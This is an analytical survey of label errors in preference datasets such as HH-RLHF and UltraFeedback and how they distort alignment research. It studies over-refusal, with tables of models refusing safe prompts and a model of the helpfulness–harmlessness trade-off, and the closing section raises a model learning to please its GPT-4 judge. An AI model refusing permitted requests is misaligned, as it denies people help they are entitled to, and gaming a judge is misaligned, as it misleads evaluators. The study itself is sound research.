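Several groups have corrupted labels on purpose to measure the damage. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using summaries of Reddit posts and Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. For each task, they trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model then wrote pairs of answers, which the researchers labelled using the scores, with between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They trained the smaller model on these pairs with DPO, then used the large reward model to measure how often its answers beat those it gave before DPO.

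Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped a little with 45% of labels wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: uniform flips, errors that were more common on close pairs, and random errors in the scores themselves. All three did about the same damage at equal rates. But in all three, the better answer in any pair was still more likely to be labeled as better, so the experiment didn't test a consistent bias like the one in the example above.

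Reward models seem even more robust. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained them on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, and reported that performance hardly suffered until 30–40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93–95% of their best accuracy, and those trained on HH-RLHF kept 79–93%.

These percentages make the remaining accuracy look better than it is, because guessing alone gives 50%. Cui and colleagues reached 67% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. A model that kept 79% of that would be 53% accurate, barely better than guessing.

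Accuracy also doesn't reflect all the damage, because it depends only on which answer gets the higher score, and uniform flips shrink the gap between scores without changing their order. Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5. This happened faster for HH-RLHF than for some of the other datasets, which they took as a sign that its labels were noisier to begin with. Some measures improved with flipping. With 30% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the reward model's calibration error, the mismatch between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Flipped labels could therefore lead to a false finding about calibration even when they don't change a finding about accuracy.

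*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found moderate random noise fairly harmless. Trained on the original labels, its reward model averaged 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The average fell to 0.804 with 25% of the labels corrupted at random and to 0.532 with all of them random. Scores on the safety questions held up especially well, perhaps because the better answer is more obvious there.

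Flipped preference labels do less harm when the better answer is obvious to the model. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved that a model's error stays close to zero over a wide range of flip rates (the share of labels reversed) if it represents the two kinds of example very differently and has enough data. If it represents them alike, the number of examples needed rises steeply. To test this, they trained Llama models to agree or disagree with statements about AI behaviour, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. They avoided HH-RLHF because an earlier estimate put the noise already in it at 25–30%.

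The model widely separated the two kinds of example on statements about a willingness to make "acausal trades" (an idea from decision theory), and its accuracy held steady up to high flip rates. On statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, the separation was less than a third as large, and accuracy soon began to fall linearly. An instruction-tuned model withstood flips better than its base version, and a smaller model did worse than both. The same amount of noise can therefore reduce accuracy more in one model than in another, as differential error requires.

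### Why noise-tolerant methods look better than they are

The rDPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues shows why hidden label errors favour methods designed to cope with them:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

$L(w,l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a record, and $L(l,w)$ is the same loss with the two answers swapped. On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the flipped records. When $e=0$, the formula reduces to plain DPO, so the correction does not help on clean data. In a test with film reviews and 40% of labels flipped, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99 and DPO reached 0.88. But DPO also reached 0.99 when it trained on the clean labels, so rDPO's whole advantage came from correcting for labels that the researchers had flipped. If the flips had been in a public dataset without anyone knowing, the same 0.11 difference would have looked like the gain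 from a better algorithm.

Some of these methods do worse than DPO when the labels are good. Cho and colleagues compared ROPO with DPO on Nectar, another preference dataset. ROPO won only 26% of comparisons on the original data, but 57% with a fifth of the labels flipped and 69% with 30% flipped. On unaltered UltraFeedback, ROPO won about 60%. This might mean that UltraFeedback has many wrong labels of its own, and 22.9% of the labels Cho and colleagues checked did conflict with an independent reward model's scores. But reward models are sometimes wrong too, and the two datasets differ in other ways. An advantage over DPO also doesn't always depend on bad labels. Cho and colleagues' own method, PLC-DPO, won 73% of comparisons on a version of Anthropic's data in which the preferred answers were better.

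When an experiment adds noise to a real dataset, the added flips come on top of an unknown number of existing errors. The factors $(1-2e)$ multiply, where $e$ is the error rate. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are already wrong, flipping another 20% at random gives a true rate of 35%, and flipping 40% gives 45%. Qu and colleagues added flips to HH-RLHF and counted how often each method's answers beat DPO's outright. At an added rate of 20%, Dr.DPO won 60.5% and rDPO 44.5%. At 40%, they won 39.9% and 41.4%, nearly a tie. The results at 20% don't show which method suits labels that are 20% wrong, since the real rate was probably much higher.

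### Test records from the same source

Testing a model on held-out records from its training dataset shows whether it has merely memorised what it trained on. This doesn't protect against wrong labels, because the same people or model judge labelled the test records in the same way.

If the errors are random, the harm is limited. The flip formula also applies to test accuracy. With 20% of test labels flipped, two reward models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 74% and 68%. The gap narrows from 10 points to 6, but the better model still scores higher.

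Consistent errors are worse than random ones. Suppose the labellers picked a longer but worse answer in one pair out of ten. A reward model that judges every pair correctly will score 90% on held-out records. A model that has learned to pick the longer answer in just those pairs will score 100%, though it is wrong a tenth of the time. Researchers who rely on this test will choose the second model.

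Some results are consistent with this account. Shen and colleagues found that larger training sets raised accuracy on held-out records from the same dataset, but often failed to raise scores on RewardBench and sometimes lowered them. The models may have learned quirks of the labels, or RewardBench may simply cover other topics. Zhang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by how well training on each one agreed with a held-out set of UltraFeedback pairs. Training on the middle third worked best. Training on the top third led to overfitting, which they attribute partly to the held-out labels being an imperfect guide to people's real preferences.

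The noise curves of Gao and colleagues have the same limitation. They trained a large reward model on the human labels in each dataset and then used it as the judge. If crowdworkers had favoured long answers, the judge would probably have scored long answers higher too, and a model trained with "no noise" would have had a high win rate because it wrote at length.

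## HH-RLHF and the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness

Researchers often describe a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training a model to avoid harm also makes it refuse requests it should answer. Bai and colleagues measured this trade-off with the data that became HH-RLHF, and many later papers cite them for it. But most of the "harmless" answers in HH-RLHF are either harmful or useless, so part of the trade-off may come from the data rather than from a conflict between the two aims.

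### What the harmless part contains

Chehbouni and colleagues audited the harmless part by hand. They sorted a random sample of 4,200 of its roughly 42,000 chosen answers into three categories. They accepted the crowdworkers' ideas of what counts as a harmful request and assessed only how the model responded to such requests.

| Category | What the chosen answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
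| Unhelpful | Makes no sense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Goes along with the request, or expresses harmful opinions about a group | 43.7% |

In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The chosen answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends he could pick instead, and the rejected answer suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The label is arguably correct, since the rejected answer is worse. Swapping the answers would fix a pair with a flipped label, but not this one, because neither order would teach a model to decline.

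Such pairs are common partly because the red-teaming conversations grew more harmful as they went on, so by the later turns both options were often bad. According to Bai and colleagues, about 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons came from the project's first and weakest assistant. The improved models of the final phase supplied 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no red-teaming data. This reliance on a weak model for red-teaming probably accounts for many of the nonsensical answers.

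Workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. All these conversations have equal weight in the dataset.

The audit's labels are uncertain. Only one auditor labelled each answer. When the auditors labelled 400 answers a second time, the two labels matched about 70% of the time, giving a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.50. Each label's overall share hardly changed, so the shares are more reliable than any single label. The categories also have no obvious place for ordinary answers to innocent questions, and a few of these may have been labelled harmful.

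Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with a different method. In *Elephant in the Room*, they had GPT-4 check the 2,307 pairs in a harmlessness test set from HH-RLHF. They classed 903 of them (39%) as toxic, meaning that even the chosen answer was harmful.

The problem also appears in BeaverTails, a later safety dataset whose annotators judged 45% of the preferred answers harmful. But BeaverTails draws on Anthropic's red-teaming data, so it is not an independent example.

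### What models learn from it

To see the effect on models, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked old models that had not had extensive safety training, so that they could attribute any refusals to HH-RLHF. Each model went through SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO, on one of three versions of the data:

- the helpful part alone, with 118,263 pairs
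- the full dataset, with 160,800 pairs
- a filtered version, with 154,076 pairs, which leaves out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young"

They tested the models on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts, such as a question about how to terminate a contract, merely look risky. The models answered each prompt 25 times, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase like "I'm sorry".

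| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
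| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones, but many of these refusals were just failures to answer. The fully trained Pythia responded to a question about how to terminate a contract with an apology and a statement that it did not understand. GPT-2 gave much the same reply to an unsafe question about "liquidating" a group of people. Phrase matching counts both replies as refusals, so a model that had only learned to say it was confused would look safe on the unsafe prompts and overcautious on the safe ones.

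The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, and in 0.1% after training on only the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues think the failed answers in the harmless part are the likely cause. The SFT step may have made this worse, because it trained the models to imitate those answers directly.

A second test used a classifier to detect toxic text instead of matching phrases. On toxic prompts, GPT-2's chance of producing at least one toxic output in 25 attempts was 54% after training on the helpful part of the dataset and 16% after training on the full dataset. This is a real reduction in harm, although a model can also produce less toxic text because it fails to understand the question.

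Refusal rates also varied with the demographic group named in the prompt. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpful part. To test whether this imbalance affects refusals, the auditors took 25 safe XSTest questions about absurd forms of discrimination against real groups and inserted each of the 50 identity terms. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

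Models trained on the filtered data refused less often for almost every identity term, which fits the idea that models had come to associate these words with harm. But on XSTest, GPT-2 trained on the filtered data also refused fewer unsafe prompts, and Pythia refused slightly more safe ones. The experiment had no control that removed the same number of pairs at random, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the identity terms.

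Model size is another limit. All three models have fewer than three billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues warned that alignment results from small models could be misleading for larger ones. The experiments show what a model can learn from HH-RLHF, but a current model might learn something different.

### Cleaning the labels

Liu and colleagues also produced a cleaned version of the dataset, CHH-RLHF. They asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better. If it picked the chosen answer at least three times, they called the pair "same". If it picked the rejected answer at least three times, they called it "opposite". They kept both kinds, the second presumably with GPT-4's label, and removed four others:

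- "empty" pairs, in which one answer is blank
- "repetitive" pairs, in which the two answers are identical
- "toxic" pairs, in which even the chosen answer is harmful
- "vague" pairs, on which GPT-4 split two to two

Cleaning removed only 5% of the training data, and 29% of the remaining pairs were "opposite". The training set had 76,256 pairs before cleaning, less than half of HH-RLHF, probably because Liu and colleagues started from a smaller derived dataset called rm-static. Fewer than 1% of these pairs were toxic, compared with 39% of the harmless test set, so the training set probably contains very little red-teaming material.

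Liu and colleagues used the cleaned data's test sets to check existing reward models, but did not train new ones on the data. On the harmless pairs, Starling-34B agreed with the labels 77% of the time, while a reward model built on GPT-J agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This casts doubt on papers that used the weaker models as judges. But the Starling models were trained on AI feedback and GPT-4 supplied the labels, so part of Starling's lead may come from biases that the feedback and the labels share.

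They trained two models with DPO on each version of the data and scored the results with Starling-34B. Cleaning raised LLaMA-7B's average score from −9.7 to −8.9 on harmlessness and from −9.4 to −9.0 on helpfulness. Pythia 2.8B also improved on both. Better data seems to have helped with both aims, but this is weak evidence about the trade-off because so little of the training data concerned harm.

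An "opposite" label means that GPT-4 and a crowdworker disagreed, and either may be wrong. Among the helpfulness test pairs that Liu and colleagues kept, 24% of those with answers from Anthropic's first model had "opposite" labels, compared with 45% of those with answers from its latest models. The share most likely rose because two good answers are harder to rank. Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

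Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) carried out the most thorough recent audit in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searching all 160,800 training pairs for labels that clash with those of similar pairs. They showed a language model one labelled pair as an example and measured how this changed the probability it gave to the recorded label of another. After repeating this with 15 neighbours for each pair, they flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual results. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most.

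Gemini identified 3,873 flawed records, including some whose labels favoured a harmful instruction over a safe refusal. It judged 32% of the flagged pairs to be flawed, compared with 15% of a random sample. The results depended heavily on which model did the judging. In the test data, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three judging models agreed on only 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38.

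Two other papers estimate the share of wrong labels. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on the original labels and flipping the 25% that contradicted its predictions, which improved DPO results. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports a much higher share, also from automatic flagging.

| Source | What decided that a label was doubtful | Share |
|---|---|---|
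| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a random sample | 15% |
| *RLTHF* | A reward model trained on the same labels | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4, in at least three of four votes | 29% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | An automatic method | 39% |

None of these figures comes from new human labels, and the highest is more than twice the lowest, so the true error rate of HH-RLHF is quite uncertain.

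Repairing the errors that Gemini found had little effect. Song and colleagues used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on the original data and, separately, on the repaired data. Accuracy on the original test set was 68.5% with the original data and 69.0% with the repaired data. They had changed only about 2% of the pairs, so a small gain is unsurprising. Their method looks for pairs whose answers are ranked in the wrong order, so it would not change the pair about the homeless man.

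### How much of the trade-off comes from the data

Half of the 100 papers that Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed mention the trade-off or an "alignment tax" as the downside of safety. Few of them could have found the trade-off by training on HH-RLHF, because an appendix to the audit lists only 16 of the 100 as using the dataset. The idea seems to have spread mainly by citation. It is still common, and *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) calls the trade-off "well documented".

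Bai and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for a separate problem, a loss of performance on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after alignment training. Their smaller models did worse on these tests after the training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. These results don't directly show whether safe models refuse too much.

Bai and colleagues found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and they attributed it partly to their own data. Some of their early models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. A model could also score well on red-teaming prompts just by declining to answer. Ideally, they wrote, a model would explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". But the data contained few examples of this because workers had picked the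 more harmful answers, so models mostly learned what to avoid. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers pick the better answer instead. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that later papers mostly left out the role of the data and treated the trade-off as inevitable.

In the original paper, preference models (Anthropic's term for reward models) trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on helpfulness data, and vice versa. This is weaker evidence of a basic conflict between the two aims than it looks, because it could happen even if every request had an answer that was both helpful and harmless. Nearly all the prompts in the harmlessness data are attempts to provoke harm, so a model can learn to prefer the less cooperative answer whatever the request, and that rule fails on ordinary requests. Models trained on a mixture of the data learned both aims, and larger models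 handled the mixture better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model and by 1.5% in their largest.

A standard model from signal detection theory helps to separate a cautious model from a confused one. Suppose a language model gives every prompt a risk score and refuses if the score is above a threshold $t$. The scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe prompts and on $d$ for harmful ones. The refusal rates are then

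$$R_{\text{safe}} = \Phi(-t), \qquad R_{\text{harmful}} = \Phi(d-t)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, which is the trade-off. How steep it is depends on $d$, the model's ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. To refuse 90% of harmful prompts, a model with $d=0.7$ must also refuse 72% of safe ones. With $d=3$ it need refuse only 4%.

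The XSTest results imply a $d$ of about 0.7 for GPT-2, 0.85 for Pythia and 0.96 for OPT after training on the full dataset. These values are low partly because XSTest uses safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Removing the identity terms left GPT-2's $d$ at about 0.7. Under this model, the filter made GPT-2 less likely to refuse both safe and unsafe prompts, but no better at telling them apart.

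Some conflict would remain even with perfect data. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't give instructions for killing someone and also be harmless. Requests are harder to handle when the answer has both good and bad uses. Suppose people ask which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Most want to avoid an accident, but a few want to cause harm. If they word the question identically, no training data can teach a model to tell them apart. Let $q$ be the share who mean harm, $h$ the average damage from answering one of them, and $b$ the average benefit to everyone else. Answering does more good than harm if $(1-q)\,b > q\,h$, but either choice leaves someone worse off. Refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group, by contrast, makes the model less helpful without making anyone safer.

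Recent models show that a low rate of harmful answers doesn't require a high rate of refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and used other language models to judge the answers. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, another test with safe prompts that look risky:

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
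|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, and Airavata did badly on both. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4%, both far below the 16–34% refused by the models in the HH-RLHF audit. But the audited models were much weaker, and the audit counted refusals differently, so the gap can't be due to the data alone.

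Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two failures was −0.03. This doesn't prove that the trade-off has disappeared, because with so few models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. Differences in ability between models could also hide a trade-off within each one.

Uneven refusals could also come from sources other than HH-RLHF. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. They compared finished models, so they could not trace this difference to any particular training data.

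Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports on safety training that mixes harmful and harmless requests. Models trained with about 22,000 harmless requests from Alpaca refused many safe prompts. Using just 248 harmless requests that shared features with the harmful ones gave a much better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

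Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) split each answer in a safety dataset into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request was a problem. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a similar level. They concluded that stock refusals encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. This supports Bai and colleagues' 2022 suspicion that a model needs examples of good responses to harmful requests. Only about one in eight chosen answers in the harmless part of HH-RLHF is acceptable, so a trade-off measured with this data is probably steeper than necessary.

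## UltraFeedback: wrong scores, leaked test questions and a single judge

GPT-4 scored every answer in UltraFeedback, so the dataset avoids the disagreements between crowdworkers that affect HH-RLHF. But one mistake in handling GPT-4's output can corrupt thousands of records, and any bias in GPT-4's scoring affects the whole dataset.

### Top scores for bad answers

UltraFeedback contains two kinds of score, both of which Cui and colleagues collected from GPT-4. For the aspect ratings, GPT-4 read all four answers to a prompt together and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four separate qualities. For the overall scores, it read one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave a score of up to 10.

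Argilla, a data annotation company, found an error in the overall scores while preparing to train its own model. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by score and noticed that some of the top-scoring ones were bad. GPT-4 had written highly negative critiques of answers with a perfect overall score of 10, which suggests that the scores were recorded incorrectly, not that GPT-4 misjudged the answers. Argilla identified hundreds of such cases, reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers, told the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr, and then narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 suspect examples.

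According to Argilla, the error affected Zephyr because its training pairs came from the overall scores. Tunstall and colleagues describe the chosen answer as the one with the "highest mean score", which would normally mean the average of the aspect ratings. When Argilla rebuilt the pairs using that average, the chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts.

An invented set of four answers shows two ways this can happen:

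| Answer | Average aspect rating | Correct overall score | Recorded overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.75 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 10 |

With the recorded overall scores, the chosen answer is D, the worst of the four. The maximum score is 10, so a bad answer wrongly recorded as a 10 will win unless another answer also has a 10. Correcting the overall scores would make B the chosen answer, but the aspect ratings favour A.

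Most of the changes must be of the milder kind, between answers like A and B, because the 2,000 suspect examples could affect at most about 3% of the 64,000 prompts. For most of the other changed prompts, the best answers were probably close or tied. Still, the two sets of scores picked the same best answer only about half the time, although both came from GPT-4. Two unrelated sets of scores would agree on one of the four answers a quarter of the time.

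Changing the chosen answer rarely reverses the preference. Suppose the chosen answer changes from B to A, and each version of the data draws its rejected answer at random from the other three. The old pair ranks B above A one time in three, and the new pair ranks A above B one time in three, so they contradict each other one time in nine. With half of the chosen answers changed, only about 6% of prompts would have the same two answers in the opposite order.

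### Zephyr and Notus

Argilla trained its model, Notus, on the new pairs. Notus started from the same SFT model as Zephyr and followed the same recipe, so the two should differ only in their preference data. These are some of the scores Argilla reported:

| Test | Zephyr (old pairs) | Notus (new pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, % of comparisons won | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
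| ARC (science questions), % | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), % | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| GSM8K (maths problems), % | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| TruthfulQA, % | 57.45 | 54.37 |

In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades 160 answers in short conversations. Argilla said Notus surpassed Zephyr on AlpacaEval and was on par with it on MT-Bench.

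These results may mean that the labels mattered little, and some evidence supports this. The noise experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest that the damage would be small if about 3% of pairs had a bad answer as the chosen one. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of two sets of UltraFeedback pairs, one based on overall scores and the other on average aspect ratings. Across 11 benchmarks, the model averaged 60.3 with the overall scores and 61.0 with the aspect ratings, compared with 56.8 before preference tuning. However, they used a version that Argilla had cleaned by hand, so this is a better test of the choice between the two kinds of score than of the effect of the wrong 10s.

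Cui and colleagues made a similar comparison with reward models trained on a mixture of UltraFeedback and other data. Using aspect ratings instead of overall scores raised accuracy from 62.0% to 65.2% on one set of human preferences, but by a point or less on three others. They suggested that aspect ratings helped because GPT-4 is more consistent when it rates the four answers together. The wrong 10s could also have contributed to the difference if they were still in the data at the time.

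Alternatively, the tests may have been too weak to detect the difference. Notus leads on AlpacaEval by about seven questions out of 805. Tunstall and colleagues report a standard error of 1.03 points for Zephyr, and the figure for Notus should be nearly the same. If the two results are independent, the difference of 0.82 points has a standard error of about 1.4, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 2 points in Zephyr's favour to 3.6 in Notus's. Pairing the results question by question might narrow this range, but differences between training runs would widen it, and there is only one model of each kind.

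The judge adds more uncertainty. Zephyr won 90.60% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, which at the time did not fix the version of GPT-4 it used as the judge. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a fixed version in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, and Zephyr won 86.3%. The change in judge, perhaps with small differences in how Zephyr generated its answers, moved its score five times as far as the new pairs did.

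AlpacaEval also leaves little room for improvement when a model already wins 90% of its comparisons. At that level, a study that treated the models' results as independent would need about 13,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point.

Both readings are probably partly right. The results make it unlikely that the wrong scores lowered Zephyr's performance by many points, but they can't rule out a loss of one or two. A loss that small would hardly matter to someone using the model, but it could change which of two training methods ranks higher in a paper.

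### Test questions among the prompts

UltraFeedback's second flaw is that its prompts include every question from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Cui and colleagues wanted prompts that would teach truthfulness, and TruthfulQA's reference answers could help GPT-4 rate honesty. The training data may therefore reflect the test's correct answers as well as its questions. Cui and colleagues checked for contamination, but only against three sets of chat test questions.

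Ivison and colleagues noticed the overlap in 2023 and left out TruthfulQA results when comparing models trained on UltraFeedback. Argilla then warned that the TruthfulQA scores of Zephyr and Notus were probably inaccurate. It later released a version of its pairs without the TruthfulQA prompts and lists that version in *preference datasets for dpo*.

The leak casts doubt on the Zephyr paper's TruthfulQA result. Tunstall and colleagues reported a score of 57.44 for Zephyr, the highest of the 7-billion-parameter models they compared and well above the 44.92 of Llama2-Chat 70B. Any average that includes TruthfulQA is also suspect. On the seven academic tests that Argilla reported, Notus averaged 52.89 and Zephyr 52.15. Without TruthfulQA, the averages are 52.65 and 51.27, and Notus's lead nearly doubles. The comparison may still be unfair even though both models trained on the leaked questions,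 because the preferred answers to those questions may have differed.

How much the leak inflates scores is less clear. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on different data in 2024 and measured how often its answers to TruthfulQA were both truthful and informative:

| Preference data used | Prompts | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.6 |
| Only the TruthfulQA part of UltraFeedback | 811 | 55.7 |
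| UltraFeedback without TruthfulQA | 60,908 | 69.3 |

The model improved by almost 13 points without training on the test questions, and training on those questions alone did not help. So a higher score after training on UltraFeedback doesn't prove that the leaked questions raised it. But 811 pairs may be too few to change a model much, and they could have a different effect within a larger dataset. Ivison and colleagues also had the model write its own answers, whereas the leaderboard scores for Zephyr and Notus came from a multiple-choice version of the test.

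The leak matters most when researchers use TruthfulQA to explain what preference tuning does. *SimPO* (2024) reports that preference tuning consistently raised TruthfulQA scores, in some cases by over 10%, and suggests that the data contains examples that emphasise truthfulness. If the training data still included the leaked questions, they could also have raised the scores.

Later work shows that the answers matter as well as the prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a way to generate new preference pairs for existing prompts. Training on answers from 30 models raised the TruthfulQA score by 12.9 points, but training on answers from only the 15 largest models lowered it by 0.3. If both experiments used the same prompts, exposure to TruthfulQA questions can't explain the difference.

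Newer data mixtures can also contain fewer test questions. *SmolTulu* (2024) measured only 0.61% overlap between TruthfulQA and the preference data for Tülu 3, a later open model. Removing TruthfulQA from the training data makes the test usable again, but it doesn't correct scores already published.

### How far other judges agree with the labels

Several studies have compared GPT-4's preferences with those of other judges. Cui and colleagues used human judges. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used the reward model FsfairX to check the order of UltraFeedback's pairs. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) reports scores for 500 random pairs from the binarized data, given by two general reward models and by the safety-rating part of one of them.

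| Study | Judge compared with GPT-4's preferences | Agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | One person | 59.7% | 33% |
| Cui and colleagues | Majority of three people | 68.6% | 33% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | FsfairX | 70–80% | 50% |
| *Helpful or Safe?* | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 73.0% | 50% |
| *Helpful or Safe?* | ArmoRM-8B, general score | 74.6% | 50% |
| *Helpful or Safe?* | ArmoRM-8B, safety score | 45.2% | 50% |

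The human figures look low partly because the judges could also call a tie, which makes chance agreement less likely. The three people, all students, agreed with one another only 55–58% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them. GPT-4 agreed more often with the majority, probably because voting removes some of each person's random variation.

But only 100 of the 400 pairs in this test came from UltraFeedback, and the other 300 from chat test sets. The result shows that GPT-4 was a reasonable stand-in for these students on mixed material. It doesn't give an error rate for UltraFeedback's labels. It also can't reveal a bias that GPT-4 and the students share, such as a preference for longer answers.

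The reward models compared answers from the dataset itself, but their disagreements with GPT-4 don't show which side was wrong. Suppose a label is correct with probability $a$, the reward model is correct with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{A+b-1}{2b-1}$$

If the labels and the reward model agree on 75% of pairs, the share of wrong labels depends on the reward model's accuracy. It is 25% if the reward model is always right, 19% if it is right 90% of the time, and 8% if it is right 80% of the time. If the reward model is right 75% of the time, all the labels could be correct. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they probably are not. Two judges that both favour long answers will agree more often than this assumption predicts, and the labels will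 look better than they are.

Djuhera and colleagues found a similar level of agreement in three other preference datasets and reached much the same conclusions with a second reward model. They suggest that some pairs contain nearly identical answers or reflect arbitrary choices. This is especially plausible for UltraFeedback, because drawing the rejected answer at random often produces close pairs.

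Skywork's makers trained it without UltraFeedback, so its 73.0% agreement is useful: the model can't simply have learned the labels it was checking. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the difference between Skywork and ArmoRM's general score could easily be due to chance.

*Helpful or Safe?* presents the 45.2% agreement with the safety score as consistent with labels that favour helpfulness over safety when the two conflict. This interpretation needs more caution because the result, though significantly below 50% ($p=0.033$), is only slightly below it. If the labels consistently went against the safety score, agreement would be close to zero.

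Most UltraFeedback prompts probably have little to do with safety, since Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add safety conversations. Suppose that in 90% of pairs neither answer is safer and the safety score is a coin toss, while in the other 10% the label always favours the less safe answer. The label and the safety score would then agree on 45% of pairs. They would also agree on 45% if no pair involved a real conflict but the safety score slightly penalised detailed answers to harmless questions. Checking only the pairs that people judge relevant to safety would help to tell these explanations apart.

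Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that "chosen" means "safer". None of UltraFeedback's four aspect ratings measures safety. If a researcher trains on its labels and finds that preference tuning weakens a model's refusals, the finding may reflect this rubric rather than preference tuning in general.

### When GPT-4 labels the data and judges the result

Zephyr was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 then judged it on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. A high score could mean that the model gives better answers, or that it has learned to give the kind of answers GPT-4 scores highly. Different test questions would not separate these explanations if GPT-4 remained the judge.

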